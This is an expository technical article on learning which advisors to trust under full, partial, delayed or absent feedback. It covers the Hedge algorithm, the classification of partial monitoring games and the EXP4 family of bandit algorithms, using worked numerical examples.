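# Learning which advisors to trust when feedback is partial, delayed or absent

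## How learning from advisors works when every outcome is seen

A decision-maker who learns from advisors faces a long series of similar choices, hears several recommendations before each one, and has to work out over time which advisors give good recommendations. The advisors may be people, computer programs or fixed rules of thumb. Statisticians and game theorists studied early versions of this problem in the 1950s, and computer scientists gave it its present form around 1990, under the name "prediction with expert advice". Most papers therefore call the advisors "experts", although they need not have any expertise.

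In the classical results, a learner (the person or program that receives the advice and makes the choice) can start without knowing which advisor is reliable and still do almost as well as if it had followed the best one from the first day. This holds even when an opponent picks the outcomes to mislead it. However, the learner must find out after each choice how every recommendation would have turned out, including the ones it ignored. Real learners often find out less than that, or find out late, or not at all. The methods for those cases are mostly adaptations of the classical one and are hard to understand without it.

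### Rounds, losses and regret

There are N advisors, K actions and T rounds. In each round, every advisor recommends an action, the learner takes one of the recommended actions, and each action turns out to have a loss between 0 (best possible) and 1 (worst possible). An advisor's loss in that round is the loss of the action it recommended, whether or not the learner took it.

Suppose a learner at a customer service desk must send each of T = 10,000 requests, arriving one at a time, to one of K = 4 departments. For every request, each of N = 8 advisors, some of them experienced clerks and some programs, names a department. Exactly one department can handle each request. Sending it there gives a loss of 0, and sending it anywhere else gives a loss of 1. When a request closes, its file shows the right department, so the learner has full feedback and can score all four choices and all eight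 advisors.

The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single advisor in hindsight. If the best of the eight would have misrouted 2,000 requests and the learner misroutes 2,150, its regret is 150. Some regret is normal because nobody knows which advisor is best until the end, but regret per round should shrink as the rounds go on.

### From following the leader to Hedge

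An obvious rule is to follow the advisor with the smallest total loss so far. This works very well if the rounds are independent draws from one fixed source. Its regret then stays below a constant however long the run lasts, and Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) sets the proof as an exercise. Against an arbitrary sequence of losses, the same rule can fail completely. Suppose there are two advisors, and in round one the first loses half a point and the second loses nothing. In every later round, the advisor with the smaller total loses a full point and the other loses nothing. A learner who follows the rule loses 9,999 points in 10,000 rounds, while each advisor loses about 5,000. An opponent can do the same to any learner whose choices it can work out in advance, which is why the better methods choose at random.

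Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, took the first step, for yes-or-no questions. Each advisor starts with a weight of 1 and the learner goes with the heavier side. Whenever the learner errs, it multiplies the weight of every advisor who was wrong by a fixed number β below 1. Setting β to 0 dismisses an advisor after one error. That is excellent if one of the eight is perfect: each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining voters, so the learner makes at most three. It is useless if nobody is perfect, because in the end there may be no voters left. With β above 0 the learner makes at most

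(ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1+β))

mistakes, where m is the number the best advisor makes. The multiplier on m is greater than 2 whatever the value of β, so if the best advisor errs 2,000 times this bound cannot fall below 4,000. Littlestone and Warmuth got rid of the factor of two by letting the learner pick an advisor at random, with probability proportional to weight.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the idea from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1, and called their algorithm Hedge. Their illustration is a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him, dividing his stake before each race according to how well each friend has done. A learner who cannot divide a decision can choose one friend at random in the same proportions and lose the same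 amount on average. At the service desk the algorithm runs like this:

1. Give each of the eight advisors a weight of 1.
2. When a request comes in, pick one advisor at random, each with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Send the request where that advisor recommends, and bear the loss.
4. Find out the loss of every advisor's recommendation, followed or not.
5. Multiply each advisor's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

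The learning rate, η (eta), sets how sharply the learner reacts to each loss. The best value for the service desk is about 0.041, which follows from the proof. At that rate, each wrong recommendation reduces an advisor's weight by 4%, and these reductions compound. Suppose one advisor loses 0.2 every round and the other seven each lose 0.4. The good advisor holds 24% of the total weight after 100 rounds, 62% after 300, and more than 99% after 1,000.

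### Why the regret stays small

The proof bounds the sum of all the weights from above and below. L is the learner's total loss, averaged over its random picks, and L* is the total loss of the best advisor.

For the lower limit, the final sum of the weights is at least the best advisor's weight, which is exp(−ηL*) because it started at 1 and shrank with each loss.

For the upper limit, each round multiplies the sum of the weights by the average of exp(−η × loss) over the advisors, with each advisor counted in proportion to its weight. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, shows that this average is at most exp(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the average loss in the same proportions. The learner follows each advisor with probability proportional to its weight, so a is the learner's expected loss in that round, and a high expected loss forces a large drop in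 the sum. The sum starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's total expected loss.

Setting the lower limit against the upper one, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which advisors are good, and it grows as η shrinks. The second comes from reacting to noise, and it grows with η. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2).

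For the service desk, each term comes to about 51, so on average the learner misroutes at most 102 more requests than the best advisor, or about 1% of the rounds. If the best advisor misroutes 2,000, the learner misroutes at most 2,102 on average, whereas the guarantee for the deterministic vote allows 4,000 or more. With a thousand advisors instead of eight, the limit of 102 extra misroutes rises only to 186.

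Freund and Schapire's original bound was looser by about a factor of two, but a second form of it is still useful. If the learner knows beforehand that the best advisor will lose at most B, the regret is at most √(2B ln N) + ln N. With B at 100, that is about 22 misrouted requests. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, derive the same form in a different way. They also treat a learner who does not know how long the run will last. Such a learner can lower η as the rounds go by. The service desk's limit then rises from 102 to 144, according to a calculation that Seldin reports. Hedge is still a standard component of newer work, such as *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026).

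About 71 of the 102 losses are unavoidable for any algorithm. If all eight advisors are right or wrong by the toss of a fair coin, the learner loses 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds, whatever it does, and so does each advisor. But the regret compares the learner with the luckiest of the eight, which on average finishes about 71 losses below 5,000. As the numbers of rounds and advisors grow, Seldin notes, the unavoidable part approaches √(T ln N / 2) itself.

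At the end of such a run, Hedge has given the luckiest coin-tosser roughly eighteen times the weight of one with average luck, though neither has any skill. The weights help keep the total loss down, but they don't measure reliability.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee compares the learner with the best available advisor, and that advisor may be bad. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, allow their algorithm to lose heavily only if none of the experts is good. If the best of the eight advisors misroutes 9,000 requests, Hedge can misroute 9,102 and still meet its bound. A learner who ignored the advice and chose departments at random would misroute about 7,500.

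Adding four constant advisors, one for each department, that always name that department keeps the learner from doing much worse than chance. At least one of them must be right 2,500 times or more, so the best advisor in the enlarged pool misroutes at most 7,500. With twelve advisors the regret limit rises from 102 to about 111, so the learner misroutes no more than about 7,611 on average. Freund and Schapire use constant advisors of this kind when they apply Hedge to repeated games. The constant advisors guarantee nothing beyond this, because no weighting scheme in this family guarantees skill that the pool lacks.

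The bound also compares the learner with a single advisor for the whole run. Suppose a clerk is always right for the first 5,000 requests and always wrong afterwards, a program does the reverse, and nobody else does better than either overall. The best single advisor then misroutes 5,000 requests, and a learner who misroutes 5,102 is within the bound, although switching from the clerk to the program after the first 5,000 would have avoided every mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth have a variant for this situation that stops shrinking a weight once it falls below a set fraction of the total, so that an advisor who improves can regain influence quickly. Its mistake bound compares the learner with the best advisor in each stretch of the run and adds a term for every change of advisor.

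The regret bound also assumes that no loss exceeds 1. If the largest possible loss is M, the bound is M times as large. If misrouting one kind of request could cause a thousand times the usual loss, the bound would rise from 102 to 102,000, more than the total loss from an ordinary mistake in every round. The bound is therefore of little use against a catastrophic mistake that no later round can repair.

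### The line that needs every outcome

The algorithm and its proof both depend on step 4, in which the learner sees every advisor's loss. Freund and Schapire call the list of these losses the "loss vector". In Seldin's version, the learner observes a whole column of losses but incurs only one of them, so with eight advisors it follows one recommendation and learns how all eight did. The proof needs every loss because the sum of the weights tracks the learner's expected loss only if every weight shrinks according to its own advisor's loss in every round. Some settings provide this information automatically. In the stock market, which is Seldin's example, the next day's prices show how any other division of the money would have done.

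In other settings, step 4 can fail in three ways. One is that the learner may see only the score of the advice it followed. A patient who takes one of several treatments finds out only how that one worked. A chatbot service that shows each user one of several candidate answers gets a rating for that answer alone. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he played. At the service desk, the learner would find out whether the chosen department solved the request, but not which department should have had it. EXP4, an algorithm descended from Hedge, uses even that result to score every advisor who named the chosen department.

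Feedback may also come late. Someone who takes a planner's advice on a pension will have to wait thirty years to learn whether it was good. A company that lets AI coding assistants choose the design of its software may need a year to see which designs are expensive to maintain, and by then it will have taken much more of their advice.

The score may also never arrive. A museum can ask several scholars who painted an unsigned portrait and never learn which of them was right. A firm that uses language models to summarise documents nobody will open again does not find out which summaries were wrong. Hedge cannot update its weights without scores, so all eight stay at 1, and in round 10,000 the learner still picks its advisor at random.

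## How much feedback is needed to learn at all

Hedge keeps regret small when the learner sees every outcome, but it cannot learn when the learner sees none. Partial monitoring is the theory of the cases in between. It defines the learner's losses separately from the feedback the learner receives. For any finite combination of the two, its main theorem determines which of four possible rates regret must grow at.

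### Losses in one table, signals in another

A partial monitoring game has a finite set of actions, a finite set of outcomes and two matrices, both of which the learner knows from the start. For each pair of action and outcome, the loss matrix gives the learner's loss and the feedback matrix gives the signal it receives. In each round, the learner chooses an action, an opponent chooses an outcome, and the learner sees only the signal. It knows its loss only if it can work it out from the signal.

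Suppose an agent recommends second-hand cameras to a dealer, one at a time. The dealer can follow the advice and buy the camera, or refuse it. The advice is good if the camera works and bad if it is broken. The dealer loses one point for buying a broken camera or refusing a working one. In one version of the game, the dealer can also order an audit, in which a technician opens the camera. This reveals whether the camera works but ruins it, so the dealer loses a point whatever the technician finds.

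| Action | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Audit (audit game only) | 1 | 1 |

With these losses, four feedback matrices make four different games.

| Game | Signal after following | Signal after refusing | Signal after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-feedback game | good or bad | good or bad | (no audits) |
| One-sided game | good or bad | nothing | (no audits) |
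| Audit game | nothing | nothing | good or bad |
| Blind game | nothing | nothing | (no audits) |

In the full-feedback game, someone publishes test results for every camera at the end of the day. In the one-sided game, the dealer tests only the cameras it buys. In the other two games, the dealer ships its cameras abroad unopened and learns nothing more about them.

Regret here compares the dealer with the best single action, such as always following or always refusing, rather than with the best advisor. A game's minimax regret is the smallest regret a learner can guarantee against the worst sequence of outcomes.

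### The four classes

The classification theorem sorts every finite game by how its minimax regret grows with the number of rounds, T.

| Class | Growth of minimax regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Which games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | none of the four |
| Easy | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | full-feedback, one-sided |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | audit |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | blind |

The best achievable worst-case regret never grows like T^0.6 or T^0.8 in a finite game. A game is trivial only if one action is best whatever happens. For example, if the dealer lost no points for passing up a working camera, the dealer could refuse every camera and never lose a point.

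The sizes in the table leave out a constant factor that differs between games. In the blind game, it is exactly one half. A dealer who tosses a coin each time loses 500,000 points on average. No dealer can guarantee less regret, because an agent whose cameras all work produces the same signals as one whose cameras are all broken.

The one-sided game is in the same class as the full-feedback game, although the dealer learns nothing about the cameras it refuses. Bandit feedback is also enough for the T^(1/2) regret rate, so a learner can lose much of the information and still only have a larger constant in its regret.

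### What the learner must be able to compare

The learner has to find out how much better one action is than another. It does not need to know the loss of either one. A game is globally observable if, for any two actions a and b, the learner can attach a number w to every signal of every action c so that, whichever outcome o occurs,

loss(a, o) − loss(b, o) = the sum over all actions c of w(c, signal of c under o).

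The dealer's loss from following minus the loss from refusing is −1 when the advice is good and +1 when it is bad. In the one-sided game, we can match this difference by assigning −1 to "good" after following, +1 to "bad" after following, and 0 to the silence after refusing, then summing over the two actions. The same two numbers work for the technician's reports in the audit game. In the blind game, the signals are the same under both outcomes, so the sum is also the same and cannot equal both −1 and +1. The blind game is therefore not globally observable, and such games are hopeless unless one action is always best.

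The learner takes one action per round, so it sees only one term of the sum. Dividing that term by the probability of taking that action makes the estimate right on average.

Local observability is a stricter condition, which also limits the actions the learner can use to get information. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best under some mix of outcomes and a small change in the mix can make either one the single best. For example, following and refusing tie when exactly half the cameras are broken. A game is locally observable if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only the signals from those two actions and from any others that tie with them at the same mix. In the one-sided game, following alone supplies the information. In the audit game, the dealer needs audits, which are never the best action. The audit game is therefore globally but not locally observable, which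 makes it hard.

The exponents follow from how many points the dealer loses to get information. Suppose either 49% or 51% of the cameras are broken, and the dealer does not know which. Telling the two cases apart takes about 10,000 outcomes. In the audit game, the dealer loses about half a point more by auditing to see an outcome than by following or refusing, so 10,000 audits add about 5,000 points of loss. A dealer who skips the audits has to guess. The wrong action loses 0.02 points more per round than the right one, or 20,000 over a million rounds, so guessing adds 10,000 on average. Either way, the regret is thousands of points.

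In the one-sided game, the dealer gets its 10,000 outcomes by following 10,000 recommendations, which loses at most 200 points more than refusing them. An opponent who wants to do more damage must bring the two cases closer together, say to 49.9% and 50.1%. A million rounds are then barely enough to tell them apart, but guessing loses only 1,000 points on average. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proves the T^(2/3) lower limit for all games without local observability. The proof uses a change in the mix of outcomes that switches which of two neighbouring actions is better without changing the signals from either.

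The price of an audit can therefore determine the game's class. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) works this out for a spam filter that may answer "don't know" at a price c and then learn the truth, a game with the same matrices as the dealer's. If audits are free, the dealer can audit every camera and never lose anything. If an audit costs 0.4, auditing is the best action whenever between 40% and 60% of the cameras are broken. The game is then easy, because the dealer gets its information from an action it would want to take anyway. The game stays easy at any positive price up to and including one half. Above one half, an audit is never the best action and the game is hard.

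### Who proved it

Rustichini introduced partial monitoring in 1999 with a less demanding measure of regret, which compares the learner with the best it could have done if it had known only how often each signal occurs. In the blind game, the best it could have done is toss a coin, so a dealer who tosses a coin has no regret despite learning nothing about the agent. Lattimore (2022) points out in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* that no game is hopeless by this measure.

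Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, used the stricter measure and found that in every finite game, either some algorithm keeps the regret to about T^(3/4) or every algorithm can suffer regret proportional to T. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the exponent 3/4 to 2/3 and showed that no algorithm can do better in one version of the audit game. Researchers already knew that games with full or bandit feedback allow T^(1/2), but they didn't know what determined whether a game's exponent was 1/2 or 2/3, or whether other exponents were possible.

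*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) classifies almost all games with two outcomes, including the dealer's. The test is quick because, with only two outcomes, an action reveals either everything or nothing. One discards the actions that are never the best and orders the rest by their loss under one of the outcomes. If only one action is left, the game is trivial. If every adjacent pair contains a revealing action, the game is easy. If some pair does not, the game is hard as long as any action reveals the outcome, even a discarded one, and otherwise it is hopeless. The audit game is hard because following and refusing are adjacent and neither reveals the outcome, while the audit, which does, is among the discarded actions.

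Bartók and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of outcomes. For opponents who choose outcomes arbitrarily, their proof excluded games with "degenerate" actions, which can tie for best but are never the only best action. An audit with a loss of exactly one half is such an action. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games in 2018 and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) removed a leftover logarithmic factor from the rate for easy games.

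The four rates depend on the lists being finite. Lattimore shows that with infinitely many possible outcomes, every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game. But if losses and signals are both linear functions of a hidden outcome, games again fall into the four classes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) proves the T^(1/2) and T^(2/3) rates for such games even when an opponent picks the outcomes.

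### Games with side information

A real dealer would look at the camera's brand and age before deciding, and would want to do as well as the best action for each kind of camera, which is a stricter comparison. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies this version. The exponents for easy and hard games stay the same, and the paper's algorithms reach them with a practical amount of computation. The paper assumes that outcomes are random, with probabilities that depend on the side information, and that the true dependence is among the models the learner considers.

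The researchers tested one algorithm on a choice between two language models. A weak model answers every question almost for free, and the learner either passes that answer on or pays one unit for a strong model's answer. Passing on a wrong answer costs more than one unit. The learner finds out whether the two answers agree only if it pays, so this is a one-sided game in which only the cautious action is informative. Over 12,648 yes-or-no questions, both versions of the algorithm had a lower average cost than an older method for easy games. A method with only a T^(2/3) guarantee was also competitive, which the researchers attributed to the short run. They chose each method's settings in hindsight and counted the strong model as always correct, so the feedback showed whether the weak model agreed with the strong one, not whether it was right.

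*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) gives an algorithm for choosing among language models when only a fixed number of answers can be rated. The algorithm's regret still grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) studies questions with several acceptable answers, where the learner sees one acceptable answer per round but is not told whether its own was acceptable. In this setting, regret can grow in proportion to T even with only two candidate rules, unless the data fit the rules in a particular way.

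### What the classes leave out

The classes describe how fast regret grows, but the constants can matter more. At a million rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2019 bound for easy games is about 20,000 in the full-feedback game, where Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 589. Their bound for hard games is about 51,000 in the audit game. Moving from one class to the next may also change regret only a little. Raising the price of an audit from 0.50 to 0.51 makes an easy game hard, but the earlier arithmetic then gives a regret of only about 2,000, compared with about 8,000 at a price of 1.

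An easy game can also have very poor feedback. In one of Di Gennaro and colleagues' examples, the feedback amounts to a rating that mixes the chosen action's loss with the average loss of all the actions. If the action's own loss makes up 1% of the rating, the game is still easy, but the learner has to multiply the difference between two ratings by 100 to recover the difference between the losses, which also multiplies the chance variation by 100.

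The theorem also applies only if the learner knows the loss matrix in advance and all its entries are finite. If a broken camera could start a fire, with a loss of 100,000 points, the one-sided game would still count as easy because buying reveals the outcome. But the regret bound grows with the largest possible loss, as Hedge's does, and a loss with no upper limit cannot go into the matrix.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes partial monitoring as a framework for "stateless" decisions, meaning that every round offers the same game whatever happened before. The theory therefore cannot represent a mistake that changes later rounds, such as one that bankrupts a dealer in round 40 and ends the game.

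Finally, the proofs for arbitrary outcomes assume that the opponent fixes the whole sequence before the first round. An agent who sends good cameras until the dealer trusts him, and broken ones afterwards, violates this assumption. The proofs also assume that the feedback matrix stays fixed. Suppose the agent learns to repair broken cameras just well enough to pass the dealer's test. Following his advice then produces the signal "good" whether the camera is good or broken. The dealer thinks it is playing the one-sided game but is playing the blind one, and it counts every broken camera it buys in the agent's favour.

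## Learning only from the advice that was followed

Under bandit feedback, the learner at the service desk finds out only whether the department it chose solved the request. Researchers call this problem "bandits with expert advice". In each round, each of the N advisors recommends one of the K actions or assigns probabilities to several, and the learner hears all the advice before it acts. Regret again compares the learner with the best single advisor.

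*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gave the standard solution, an algorithm called EXP4. It runs Hedge on estimated losses because the learner cannot see most of the real ones.

### One round of EXP4

The learner gives each advisor a weight of 1 before the first round. In the simplified version that Seldin presents, each round then has six steps:

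1. Collect the advice.
2. Give each action a probability equal to the share of the total weight behind it. An advisor who divides its recommendation divides its weight in the same proportions.
3. Draw an action with these probabilities and take it.
4. Observe the loss of that action and divide it by the action's probability. The result is the action's estimated loss. Every other action gets an estimated loss of 0.
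5. Charge each advisor the estimated loss times the probability that this advisor gave to the action. An advisor who named the action outright pays the full amount, and one who named a different action pays nothing.
6. Multiply each advisor's weight by exp(−η × its charge).

Suppose three advisors each have a weight of 1, two recommend A and one recommends B, and η is 0.1. The learner takes A with probability 2/3. If it draws A and loses 1, the estimated loss is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, so the learner multiplies the weights of the first two advisors by exp(−0.15), about 0.861. The third advisor's weight stays at 1. Their shares of the total weight change from a third each to about 0.316, 0.316 and 0.367.

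The third advisor's share has grown although nobody knows whether B would have worked. This causes an error in any single round, but the errors cancel on average. The learner draws B half as often as A, but if B also loses 1, the learner assigns the third advisor a loss of 3 when it draws B, which is twice the loss it assigns each of the other two when it draws A.

The general proof takes one line. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in some round. With probability p(a) the learner takes the action, and the estimate is loss(a)/p(a). Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average is therefore

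p(a) × loss(a)/p(a) + (1 − p(a)) × 0 = loss(a).

An advisor's charge is a sum of these estimates weighted by the probabilities in its advice, so each charge is also right on average, and so is the total over the run. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, and they call the division by p(a) importance weighting. This holds for any losses, even ones picked by an opponent. But the learner must know p(a) exactly, and p(a) must be above 0 for every action that an advisor recommends. EXP4 meets both conditions because the learner computes the probabilities itself and no weight ever reaches 0. Someone who judges advisors from another person's records often cannot rely on either condition.

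If all the advisors name the same department, the learner chooses it with probability 1 and every advisor gets the same loss, so their shares don't change. The learner can find out which advisors are better only when they disagree. A success also changes no weights, because the loss is 0. This wastes information at the service desk, where only one department can handle each request, so a success proves that the other three were wrong. EXP4 doesn't use this information because it has to work in games where one action's loss reveals nothing about the others.

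### Where the factor K comes from

Hedge's proof carries over to the estimated losses except for one step. That step uses Hoeffding's lemma in a form that requires losses between 0 and 1, but an estimated loss can be far larger than 1. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for all x ≥ 0, replaces the lemma. The second term of the regret bound is then η/2 times the sum over rounds of the average squared estimated loss, weighted by the advisors' weights in each round.

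That average is easy to bound when every advisor names a single action. If the learner takes action a, the advisors who recommended it hold a share p(a) of the weight, and each pays at most 1/p(a). The average squared charge is at most p(a) × 1/p(a)², which is 1/p(a). The learner takes action a with probability p(a), so this action contributes at most p(a) × 1/p(a) = 1 to the average over the draw. All K actions together contribute at most K, whereas with full feedback the same quantity is at most 1. Because the charges are right on average, the bound applies to the real losses too:

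regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2.

The best η is √(2 ln N / (KT)), which gives a bound of √(2KT ln N). For the service desk, η is about 0.010, a quarter of Hedge's rate, and on average the learner misroutes at most 408 more requests than the best advisor. With full feedback the bound was 102. The missing outcomes account for a factor of √K, or 2, in this fourfold increase, and the cruder inequality accounts for the other factor of 2. Analysing Hedge with the same inequality would give a bound of 204.

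A simpler method is to treat each advisor as an action, draw one, and score only that advisor. Auer and colleagues considered this and rejected it because the number of advisors, N, then replaces the number of actions, K, in the bound. The bound for the service desk would be 577 instead of 408. With 1,000 advisors it would be about 11,750, more than the number of rounds, while EXP4's would be 743. EXP4's bound is much smaller because the algorithm uses one observed loss to score every advisor who recommended the action.

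The number of advisors can therefore be enormous. Suppose requests come in ten types, and the advisors are all the fixed rules that assign one of the four departments to each type. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such rules, and EXP4's bound against the best of them is about 1,050. Keeping the computation manageable is harder. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, point out that the learner needs to update only the advisors who recommended the action it took. If it can look them up quickly, the work depends on how many there are, not on N. In this example, that is still about a quarter of a million updates in a typical round.

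The opposite case is few advisors and many actions, as when eight programs each write their own answer to a question. McMahan and Streeter, in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2009), noted that EXP4's bound is poor in this case and designed another algorithm for it. If every advisor names a single action, the derivation above already helps, because it needs to count only the actions that somebody recommends, and eight advisors can recommend at most eight.

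The original EXP4 differs from Seldin's version in that it counts rewards instead of losses and takes a completely random action in a small fraction of the rounds. The random actions matter when the learner counts rewards, because an action that does badly early on may otherwise never be tried again, and the learner would miss any later improvement. When the learner counts losses, an untried action's total stays the same while the others' totals grow, so its probability rises without random actions. At the service desk, the original version would act at random in about 2.3% of the rounds, and its bound would be 777.

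### Bad runs behind a good average

The bound of 408 is an average over the learner's random draws, and a single run can be much worse. Suppose an advisor with 1% of the weight is the only one to recommend a department. If the learner draws that department and loses, the charge is 100, which reduces the advisor's weight by 64% after one mistake. Auer and colleagues traced the problem to the variance of the estimates, which can be as large as 1/p(a). In their algorithm 1/p(a) can reach about √T. Over T rounds the variance can add up to the order of T^(3/2), so the regret of one run might be as large as the square root of that, T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T.

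In their repair, the learner adds a bonus proportional to 1/p(a) to each action's estimated reward in every round, whether or not it took the action. Actions that it rarely takes get the largest bonus, because their estimates are the least certain. They proved the result for a learner without advisors, whose regret is measured against the best single action. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, their formula limits the regret to about 4,460 with 99% probability. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) states the guarantee with other settings and smaller constants, which lower the limit to about 1,995. The bound on the average regret in the same game is 333, so the proven limit is much higher when it has to hold with near-certainty. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) extended the bonus to learners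 with advisors. Its algorithm, EXP4.P, keeps the regret to the order of √(KT ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Neu's later method, implicit exploration, needs no bonus. The learner divides the observed loss by p(a) plus a small constant instead of by p(a) alone. If the constant equals η, the estimate of 100 in the example falls to about 50. The estimates are now too low on average, mostly for actions the learner rarely takes, but they can no longer grow without limit. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) applies the method to EXP4 and proves that the average regret is at most 2(ln N)/η + 3ηKT/2. With the best η, this bound is 999 for the service desk. That is higher than 408, but the guarantee is stronger because it compares the learner with the advisor who turned out best in that particular run, even if earlier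 draws influenced the later losses.

### The exact rate

EXP4's regret bound grows like √(KT ln N), and for a long time nobody knew whether another algorithm could do better. Kale (2014) improved the rate to √(KT ln(N/K)) as a by-product of studying a learner who can hear only some of the advisors. Seldin and Lugosi (2016) proved that every algorithm must incur regret of at least order √(KT ln N / ln K) and conjectured that this was the true rate. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) refuted the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* by proving a lower bound that matches Kale's rate.

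| Result | Growth of regret | With K = 100, N = 10,000, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4, upper limit | √(KT ln N) | 30,300 |
| Seldin and Lugosi, lower limit | √(KT ln N / ln K) | 14,100 |
| Kale, upper limit, and Chase and colleagues, lower limit | √(KT ln(N/K)) | 21,500 |

The table omits constant factors. The matching limits hold when there are at least twice as many advisors as actions. When actions outnumber advisors, the rate is √(TN).

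The proof of the lower limit divides the actions into K/2 pairs and the advisors into K/2 batches of about 2N/K advisors, one batch for each pair. In every round, exactly one action in each pair is right, and each advisor recommends one of the two actions in their batch's pair. All the advisors choose between the two at random, except for one hidden advisor who does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε.

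A learner who tries either action in a pair finds out which of the two was right, so it can score every advisor in the batch. It still needs on the order of ln(N/K)/ε² rounds to tell whether the batch contains the skilled advisor, because the luckiest of many guessers looks skilled for about that long. Those rounds give no information about the other batches, so searching all of them takes about K ln(N/K)/ε² rounds. If T is smaller than that, the learner usually has not found the skilled advisor, and it loses about ε per round compared with following that advisor. The opponent picks the ε at which the search just fails to finish, which is about √(K ln(N/K)/T). The regret is then about εT, or √(KT ln(N/K)).

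The proof also has to handle a learner that hears the advice before it acts, since it could wait until a batch's advisors happened to split in an especially informative way and examine the batch only then. Earlier proofs of the same limit avoided this problem by restricting the learner to choices that ignore the current round's advice. Chase and colleagues instead let the opponent react to the learner. A batch's advisors repeat the same advice until the learner tries one of the batch's actions, and then draw new advice, so the learner gains nothing by waiting. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the limit also holds against an opponent who fixes everything in advance.

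Their result is informative only about how fast regret grows, because the constant in the proof is so small (one hundred-thousandth). With 101 actions, 5,001 advisors and a million rounds, the proof guarantees a regret of at least about a tenth of a point.

### Advisors who are still learning

EXP4's guarantee compares the learner with the advice that each advisor gave during the run. This is the wrong comparison for an advisor who would have improved with practice. Suppose a clerk misroutes 20% of requests, while a program misroutes 50% until it has handled 1,000 itself and 5% afterwards. Over 10,000 requests, following the program from the start would misroute about 950, while following the clerk would misroute 2,000.

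With these two advisors and four departments, the best η for EXP4 is about 0.006. The program's share of the weight starts at one half and shrinks steadily, and the learner sends it only about 400 requests in the whole run, short of the 1,000 it needs to improve. The learner misroutes roughly 2,120 requests, well within its regret bound of 235 relative to the clerk. The program's final record accurately shows an error rate of 50%, but the rate stayed that high because the learner stopped using the program.

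*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with Corral, an algorithm that chooses among several learning algorithms. In each round, Corral draws one of them at random and takes the action it proposes. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw, passes the result back to that algorithm, and reports a loss of 0 to the others. The feedback to each algorithm is therefore right on average, but nonzero losses are rare and large.

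Corral protects algorithms that start slowly in two other ways. The probability of choosing a poorly performing algorithm falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far, instead of exponentially, so Corral still chooses it sometimes late in the run. When an algorithm's probability has fallen far enough, Corral also raises the learning rate for that algorithm, so a few good results quickly restore its probability.

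The guarantee depends on how well the algorithms learn from rare feedback. EXP4 does fairly well, since its regret grows by a factor of only about √ρ if it gets feedback in one round out of ρ. For M algorithms of this kind, Corral's regret is about √M times what the best of them would have had alone, apart from logarithmic factors. The program in the example does worse. Dividing the losses corrects their average, but the program still learns less from 400 enlarged losses than it would from feedback on all 1,000 requests.

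### Advisors who react to the learner

An advisor's later advice may also depend on whether the learner followed the earlier advice. Suppose another clerk takes care only if the learner followed him on the previous request. He misroutes 5% of requests when he takes care and 50% when he doesn't. A program misroutes 20% either way. At first the learner follows each of them half the time, so the clerk misroutes about 27%. This is worse than the program, so the learner follows him less often, which makes him careless more often, and the learner follows him even less. The learner ends up following the program and misroutes about 2,000 requests. Its regret is small because the clerk's record is even worse by then. If it had always followed the clerk, it would have misrouted about 500.

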